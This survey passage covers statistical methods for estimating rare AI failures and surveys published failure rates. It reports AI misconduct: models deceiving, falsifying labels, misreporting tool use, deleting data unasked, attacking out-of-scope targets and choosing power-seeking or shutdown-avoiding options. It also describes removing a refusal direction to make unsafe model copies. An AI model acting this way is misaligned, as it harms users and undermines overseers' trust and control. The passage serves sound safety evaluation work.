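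This argument does not apply to prompts written by adversaries. A distribution learned from samples is also least accurate for inputs that are rare or absent in those samples, and an error there can change the estimate of a rare failure by a large factor. According to the overview, the Center has spent very little time on these problems so far, although it now regards them as well-defined technical questions.

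## Estimating rare failures by guided sampling

When p is one in a million, sampling from D at random produces about one failure per million runs of the model. Guided sampling uses knowledge of the model to produce failures more often, then corrects for this when estimating p. It works on much larger networks than the methods that calculate p from the weights. Its main weakness is that it can greatly underestimate p without any sign of a problem.

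### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution Q, the proposal, in which failures are common. Let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't. Then p is the sum of D(x)f(x) over all inputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

> p = Σ D(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [D(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from Q, so a tester can estimate it from n such draws:

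> estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = D(x)/Q(x)

If Q makes an input a thousand times as likely as D does, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p, as long as Q can produce every failing input that D can.

The best possible proposal draws only failing inputs, each in proportion to its probability under D. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives p exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, so real methods try to approximate it.

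An unbiased estimate can still be nearly useless. Suppose a model fails only on a coded prompt, which has a probability of one in a million under D, and on a prompt in verse, which has a probability of nine in a million. The true p is then ten in a million. A tester who knows only about the coded prompt uses a proposal that draws it half the time and draws the verse prompt once in a million draws. A failure on the coded prompt has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, while a failure on the verse prompt has a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁶, or 9.

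In 1,000 draws the coded prompt comes up about 500 times, which gives an estimate of one in a million. About 999 testers in 1,000 get roughly this result, which is a tenth of the true value. The other one draws the verse prompt and gets an estimate of about 0.9%, roughly 900 times the true value. The average over all testers is exactly the true value, ten in a million. The 999 can't tell they are wrong, because the error they estimate from the spread of their own results is only 3%. If the proposal could never draw the verse prompt, the average would also be wrong, and more draws wouldn't correct it.

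### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a proposal. It needs a score that shows how close the model is to failing on an input, and it breaks one rare event into several common ones. If L₁ < L₂ < … < L₆ are rising levels of the score and reaching L₆ counts as a failure, then

> p = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L₆ given score ≥ L₅).

If each of the six factors is 0.1, p is one in a million. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

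1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and set L₁ so that the 100 with the highest scores are above it.
2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy through a series of small random moves. Reject any move that takes the score below L₁, and accept the others at a rate that keeps the inputs distributed as D would distribute them above that level.
4. Set L₂ so that 100 of the changed inputs are above it, and repeat until the level reaches failure.

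With ten moves per copy, the six levels take about 51,000 runs of the model. If the moves are thorough enough to make the copies independent, the typical error is about 23% of p. Random testing would need more than 18 million runs for the same precision.

Webb and colleagues were the first to apply the method to image networks. Their score was the network's output for the highest-scoring wrong label minus its output for the correct one, and their moves were small random changes to the picture. Such a score usually rises gradually as a picture gets closer to causing an error. In the toy model with one failing 30-bit string, the score might be the same on every other string. Splitting would then have no differences in score to guide its search and would do no better than random testing.

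### Rare prompts

Text is harder to search than pictures because a prompt can't change by a tiny amount. Wu and Hilton compared four methods on language models with 1, 2 and 4 layers, and counted it as a failure when a model's top-scoring next token was a particular rare one. They used eight simple prompt distributions, such as random English words, Spanish text or hexadecimal characters, and drew each token independently.

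For each distribution, they picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They found these probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts. Each method was then allowed only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first calculates how much each possible token at each position tends to raise the target token's score, and gives tokens that raise it a higher chance of being sampled. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match. The second method changes a prompt one token at a time, favouring prompts that give the target a high score. Wu and Hilton adapted its way of choosing replacements from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They point out that any search for failing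 inputs can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights.

Their measure of error depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate, and equals r − ln r − 1. An exact estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The average errors were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
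| Normal curve fitted to the target's score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, walk through prompts | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. The walk overtook the simpler version as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton think is because tokens interact more in larger models.

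These scores make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, which would make the error infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer with a real model wouldn't know any of those probabilities. The reference values are also noisy for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

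Importance sampling over prompts requires finding prompts that cause the failure, which can be impossible even when p is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 scrambles the input into a code designed to be impossible to reverse, so nobody can find an input with a given hash. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

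Quadratic logit decomposition is an attempt to estimate p without such a search. Just before the model chooses a token, its internal activity is a list of 512 numbers that determines the score of every possible token. The method records this list for 65,536 random prompts and splits each list into two parts: the amount along one direction that matters for the target token, and everything else. Combining every first part with every second part makes about 4.3 billion artificial lists. The estimate of p is the share of these lists that would produce the target token.

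Suppose the target appears only when both parts are large, and each part is large for one prompt in 10,000. The sample then contains, on average, between six and seven large first parts and as many large second parts. They form about 43 pairs, or one in 100 million of all possible pairs. If the parts are independent, this is the correct probability of the target, even though the sample almost certainly contains no prompt that produces it.

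The method rescales the lists so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x². If the two parts in the earlier example were always large on the same prompts, the true probability would be one in 10,000. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption caused the remaining error.

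### Why the ranking depends on the cost of underestimates

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the independence assumption with multilevel splitting, using the same models and prompt distributions. The method searches over activation vectors instead of prompts. It scores each vector by the target token's margin over the strongest alternative, then repeatedly copies and modifies the highest-scoring vectors. A distribution fitted to activations on real prompts keeps the modified vectors realistic. Because the vectors are continuous, the method can make small changes, and it never has to find an actual prompt.

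They also introduced a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they no longer needed the curve fitted to the true probabilities. Without that curve, importance sampling over prompts often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. A parameter in the new measure controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

Under a measure that penalizes overestimates and underestimates nearly equally, splitting beat every other method on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the 2-layer model. Under Wu and Hilton's measure, which penalizes underestimates more, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting. Its estimates for the rarest tokens tend to be too high, so it rarely incurs the larger penalty.

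Wu and Hilton's measure can favor a less accurate method. For example, method A's estimates might always be ten times too high, while method B's are five times too high on half of the tokens and five times too low on the rest. B is always closer to the truth, but its average error under this measure is 1.60, compared with 1.40 for A. If overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, B's error would be less than half of A's. Someone deciding whether to release a model that could do serious harm may prefer estimates that err on the high side, but these could also lead auditors to investigate many problems that hardly ever occur.

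In its ideal form, splitting gives an unbiased estimate of a probability under the distribution it samples from. Here it samples from a distribution fitted to the one that real prompts produce, so its estimate for real prompts can be biased if the fit is poor. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their method's worst underestimates, on hexadecimal prompts, to a poor fit in the tails.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

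For a deployed chatbot, a tester may also want the elicitation probability of one particular prompt. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the same question many times. When Angell and colleagues did this with their 313 harmful requests, using no jailbreaks, the rise they saw for Llama-3.1-8B also appeared in four other openly available models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one deterministic answer | Requests with a harmful answer: 10,000 sampled answers |
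|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more of them.

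Taking 10,000 samples per request requires a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with an unsafe version of each model as the proposal. They made the unsafe version by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They compared the average activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction linked to refusing, then partly removed that direction. The weight of an answer is the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the steered model would.

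For example, suppose the original model begins its answer with "Sure" once in a thousand tries and the steered model does so half the time. After that word, both models continue with the same probabilities. An answer that begins with "Sure" has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 100 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and all 100 begin with "Sure", the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 100 × 0.002/500, or four in 10,000. In 500 answers from the original model, the tester would probably have seen no harmful ones.

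In practice the two models keep differing after the first word, and the weight multiplies the differences over all the tokens. If they differ by 5% at every token in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token answer changes by a factor of 17,000. Stronger steering therefore produces harmful answers more often but also makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by switching to the original model after the first few tokens. They also mixed the two models' probabilities at each token so that the proposal could produce every answer the original model could, but with an even mixture the weight of a 100-token answer could still be as high as 2¹⁰⁰. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer, when to switch and how much to mix.

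The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, each tested with 20 harmless but leading questions.

The comparison excluded requests with no harmful answer among the 10,000 plain samples, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. Some estimates are much lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For one rewording of that question, the same model's estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates do produce harmful answers, but it can't show whether the 5 × 10⁻¹² estimate is right or is too low because the steered model never wrote the harmful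 answers that account for most of the true probability.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model trained to produce the event more often, with a penalty that grows when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. The training needs a smooth signal that rises as the event gets closer, but no examples of the event. They used more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, for which they had separately estimated reference values.

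For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for training. On GPT-2 Small, a model with 120 million weights, 95% of the estimates made with 128 samples each were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. The largest model in these tests had 2.6 billion weights.

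*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from statistical physics that needs no separate proposal model. The technique starts from one complete answer, cuts it at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours the rare property. The paper uses it to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the technique on their own events, it found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the small steps the technique takes.

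### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A developer often has another version of a model in which the failure is common, such as a copy from before safety training. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use such a version to estimate the failure rate of the safe model. Their method, logit path extrapolation, blends the two models' next-token scores in varying proportions, measures how often each blend fails, and extends the trend to the safe model.

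Suppose a blend with 40% of the original model fails in 10% of its answers, one with 60% fails in 1%, and one with 80% fails in 0.1%. Each step divides the rate by ten, so the original model should fail about once in 10,000 answers. If the step from 80% to 100% divided the rate by 100 instead, this estimate would be ten times too high, and we couldn't tell from the measurements. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the failure rate usually follows a straight line while the rate is below 50%, but they have no proof that it must, and they say the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

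They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the refusal direction removed. From 200 harmful requests, they kept those that the original model refused 100 times in a row. The task was to predict which of these would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries. Their method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. They reported this reduction for sorting prompts into riskier and safer ones, but not for estimating the rates accurately. The method also did better than importance sampling, but that comparison used the modified model as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

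Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduce the number of answers that a judge has to label. They study Qwen3-8B after further training to write secure code. In one task, the model has to compare two secret passwords in a way that always takes the same time. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time this takes can give away part of the secret. Two thousand answers usually contain no failure. ALE estimates the rate in three stages:

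1. **Amplify:** Reverse the change that the training made to the token probabilities, and keep going past the original model until failures are common.
2. **Locate:** Measure how far the answers at each strength differ from the original model's, and use this to choose a point where the trend should still be straight. This stage needs no labels.
3. **Estimate:** Label 1,024 answers at that point to get the failure rate and its slope, then extend the line back to the model of interest.

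A single batch can give the slope because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. The slope of the failure rate's logarithm is therefore the average, over failing answers, of how quickly each answer's log-probability changes with the strength. The token probabilities that the models compute while writing are enough to calculate this average. In the password task, 124 of the 1,024 amplified answers failed.

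Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates down to a few in 100,000. Every direct count included at least five failures, so the test doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for rarer failures. It also covers only one model and short pieces of code.

Reichherzer and colleagues used the same 1,024 answers for importance sampling. On short expressions, where a failure takes only one form, both approaches worked well. On longer functions, which can fail in several ways, the results were very different. The table shows five of the twelve cases. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the direct count, and coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared in the amplified sample.

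| Direct failure rate | Extrapolation ÷ direct | Importance sampling ÷ direct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 0.81% | 1.52 | 1.05 | 100% |

The first two rows are real cases of the problem with the verse prompt. In the first, the amplified model never wrote the code that causes most of the real failures, and the estimate was about 75 times too low. The 95% interval calculated from the sample ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so it did not reveal the error. In the second, one rare failure appeared once and raised the estimate to 11 times the direct count.

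Extrapolation did better here because it requires only the trend, not examples of every kind of failure. Its estimates were still off by a factor of eight in the third row and a factor of five in the fourth. A tester can't use coverage to decide which method to trust, because calculating coverage requires the direct count.

### Copying promising partial answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model and changes only how it allocates samples. Its method, which is close to multilevel splitting, pauses many answers partway through, groups similar ones, and copies answers from the rare groups while dropping some from the common ones. Each answer has a weight, and the copying and dropping don't change a group's total weight.

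Suppose 1,000 answers each start with a weight of 0.001. After ten tokens, 990 look like refusals and ten look like the start of a helpful answer. The method drops some refusals and copies the helpful openings until there are 500 of each. Each refusal now has a weight of 0.99/500, and each helpful opening has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If five of the 500 helpful openings end in a harmful answer, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 1,000 answers would contain a harmful one about one time in ten.

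The estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester forms the groups, because the original model writes every token. Bad groups only make the estimate noisier. But if a harmful answer needs an opening that the model writes once in a million tries, 1,000 partial answers will almost certainly not include that opening, so the tester can't copy it.

Liu and colleagues grouped answers first by the model's internal activity and later by a harmfulness score. They estimated the probability that a small story-writing model would produce a toxic story. About a million plain samples gave an estimate of 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version's estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, but they varied from run to run by more than their average. By the paper's calculation, this version was only 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling, and a version that grouped answers by the score alone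 was less efficient than plain sampling.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. In three categories, the average estimates differed from the reference by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the steered importance sampling of Angell and colleagues. The harmful answers in this test had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so they were not very rare.

With this method, a tester can change the definition of harm afterwards and reuse the same answers. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that 2.89 stories in 10,000 counted as toxic instead of 0.44, their estimate with one choice of groups was off by 1.2%. The steered proposal, which was tuned to the original, higher threshold, gave an estimate less than half the true value because it had rarely produced the milder cases.

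### Guarantees and upper limits

The methods differ in what makes their estimates right, and in how rare a failure anyone has been able to check with plain sampling.

| Method | What the estimate relies on | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Unbiased with separate positions; approximately so with the walk | 10⁻⁹, from 4.3 billion prompts |
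| Quadratic logit decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Independence of two parts of the activity | 10⁻⁹, from the same prompts |
| Splitting on internal activity (Parulekar and Liu) | A fitted distribution of activity | 10⁻⁹, from the same reference values |
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Unbiased | About 10⁻⁴, from 10,000 answers per request |
| Logit path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | A straight line in the logarithm of the rate | About 10⁻⁵, from 100,000 answers per request |
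| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | A straight line in the logarithm of the rate | A few in 100,000, from direct counts |
| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | Unbiased | About 10⁻⁵, from a million answers |

Unbiasedness limits only how often large overestimates occur. An unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds twice the true value at most half the time, since otherwise its average would be too high. Suppose a developer claims that p ≤ ε, and a tester runs importance sampling five times independently. If all five estimates are above 2ε, the tester can reject the claim with 97% confidence, because this would happen at most one time in 32 if the claim were true.

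No similar rule limits how often the estimate is too low, as the 999 testers who never saw the verse prompt show. Unbiased estimates alone can therefore refute a probabilistic claim but can't support one. A tester who needs an upper limit on the failure rate can draw half of the inputs from D itself, which keeps every weight at or below 2. But failures that the proposal misses can appear only in that half, so supporting an ε of one in a million again takes millions of draws.

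## Forecasts and failure records at deployment scale

Failures too rare to appear in testing can occur many times in use. If p is one in a million and users send a billion queries drawn from D, the expected number of failures is 1,000. This number is proportional to both p and the number of queries. Two models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ by an order of magnitude in how often they fail in use, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* points out.

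Angell and colleagues note that language models receive billions of queries every day. In their example, a service that gets a million queries a day, each with a probability p of one in a million of producing a harmful answer, gives one harmful answer a day on average. If the queries are independent, about 63% of days have at least one. The expected number of failures in a billion queries is below one only if p is below one in a billion, and supporting that with random testing takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. A developer can instead extrapolate from a smaller test, or release the model and count its failures.

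### Extrapolating to the worst query

Even in a test with no failures, some queries come closer to causing one than others. Jones and colleagues developed a forecasting method at Anthropic that uses these differences. It needs the elicitation probability of each test query, written q here, and works as follows:

1. Draw m test queries from D and measure q for each.
2. Turn each q into a score, −log(−log q). The score rises with q and has no upper end, so a forecast can never exceed 100%.
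3. Rank the queries by score. The share of all queries in D that score at least as high as the one in place i is roughly i/(m + 1).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithms of their shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. Turning the score at that point back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest and lowest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, in which the logarithm of the share above a score, plotted against that score, is nearly a straight line.

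Suppose a tester tries 999 queries. The worst has a q of one in 10,000, the tenth worst has a q of one in 100 million, and the other eight lie on the line between them. The forecast is then:

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| One in 1,000 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| One in 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Forecast |
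| One in 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |
| One in a million | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |

The score rises by 0.69 for every tenfold increase in rarity. Sampling one answer to each of the 999 queries would almost certainly have shown no failure, but among a million queries the tester should expect one for which about a third of sampled answers are harmful.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on their queries about 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models and the corresponding base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests, q was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a model can compute in a single pass without sampling. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means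 the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen q | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

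Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The forecasts were less accurate in the cases where a developer would most need them. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, and some options involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. On questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

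If a failure is any answer with useful instructions, rather than one particular sentence, measuring the failure rate requires sampling many answers to each query. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts had an average error of 17 points, and 75% correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues report that such forecasts can also use estimates from importance sampling, which would require fewer samples.

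None of these tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would have taken millions or billions of queries. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they also found that it tends to overestimate, and by more as the forecasts get longer.

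### Training models to fail predictably

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an ICML 2026 paper, explains why these forecasts are usually too high and proposes training the model to make them more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) develop the same analysis and training method in detail in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

The overestimates come from the third step of the method. With 1,000 test queries, the method treats the highest score as a one-in-1,001 event. The true rarity varies from sample to sample, with a geometric mean of about one in 1,780. The error is much smaller for the tenth-highest score, which the method treats as one in 100 when the geometric mean is one in 105. The line is therefore based on a roughly tenfold increase in rarity between the two scores, when the increase is typically 17-fold. This makes the scores appear to climb too quickly with rarity,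 so the forecast tends to be too high.

The forecast can instead be too low if the true curve bends upwards beyond the test data, or if the test lacks a rare kind of query that is much more dangerous than the rest. If one query in 10,000 uses a working jailbreak, a test of 1,000 queries will probably include none, and the forecast will be based only on queries without one.

Forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. Developers therefore cannot rely on a tendency to overestimate on one set of prompts as a safety margin for another.

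No forecaster can predict the scores of rare queries if the common ones carry no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. Their training repeats these steps:

1. Split a large set of inputs at random into a small "fit set" and a larger "deployment set".
2. Forecast the highest scores in the deployment set from those in the fit set.
3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

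A separate penalty keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original. Because a model can become more predictable by failing more often, a rule blocks any part of the adjustment that works by making an input riskier. In one experiment without this rule and with a fixed split, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 11% to over 50%.

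That experiment was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had to keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a fit set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the rule in place reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

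The new training had a smaller advantage in other tests. In a game where an agent crosses a grid and avoids traps, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training for a higher score did. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

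The risk score in the password game depends only on the first token of a reply, so a trained model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on a larger model by sampling 8,064 full replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained one in none. By the zero-failure bound, this result supports a leak rate of at most 0.04% on those prompts. They trained no model with more than 8 billion weights, and tested new inputs only of the kinds used in training. The method also needs a deployment-sized set of inputs for training, so it saves the most work when a developer has to make many similar forecasts.

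### Rates that developers publish

Developers also publish directly measured failure rates, often in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's card for o1, in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of the model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts. They also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues on training models not to scheme, which found no misgrading by o4-mini in 2,800 runs after this training. Reichherzer and colleagues warn that a result of zero gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

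OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger sample, in which OpenAI simulated the model's use inside the company by giving it 54,218 past coding tasks. A monitor graded the severity of its actions from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. In a separate test by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, Astra could falsify data labels in a simulated research task.

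The limits below are one-sided, at 95% confidence, and assume independent runs and a perfect judge.

| Model and behaviour | Failures | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| o1: flagged for deception | About 170 in 100,000 | 0.19% |
| o4-mini: misgrading | 0 in 2,800 | 0.11% |
| Astra: false labels | 17 in 10,000 | 0.25% |
| Astra: false labels, after the prompt explained the harm | 0 in 20,000 | 0.015% |
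| Astra: severity 3 or 4 | 34 in 54,218 | 0.084% |
| Astra: severity 4 | 0 in 54,218 | 0.0055% |

The lowest limit in the table still allows 55 severity-4 actions in a million tasks. A report of zero failures means little without the number of runs.

Comparing two models takes fewer runs than showing that a failure rate is very low. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, received 73 flags at severity 3 or above on the same coding tasks, compared with Astra's 34, which is good evidence that Astra does better on those tasks. OpenAI regards the result mainly as a signal about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently.

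Small changes in the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment and counted how often it attacked targets outside the challenge. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left open whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled this out.

### Tested rates and real traffic

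The most direct check on a published rate is to measure it again after release. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model. They predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and used the same automatic graders for the predicted and real rates. They also made predictions after the fact for two earlier models.

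Across the 60 comparisons, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

The simulation did well partly because many of the rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall, and the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate for eight of them.

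The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, and less from changes in what users asked. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A confidence interval around the simulated rate does not account for such differences because it covers only sampling error.

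Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. So even old public data can give a usable estimate for common misbehaviour. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

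### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest public failure record of any AI system that makes safety-critical decisions. Human driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the zero-failure bound to calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

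Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, has almost reached that distance. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
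| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be nearly three times as high and still be far below the human rate. Deaths are much harder to compare because, at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three over this distance. Even a record with no deaths would barely support the claim that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

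The method behind these figures comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on about three crashes and has a 95% interval from 0.09 to 1.2, so the later figure of 0.67 doesn't show that the cars became less safe. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

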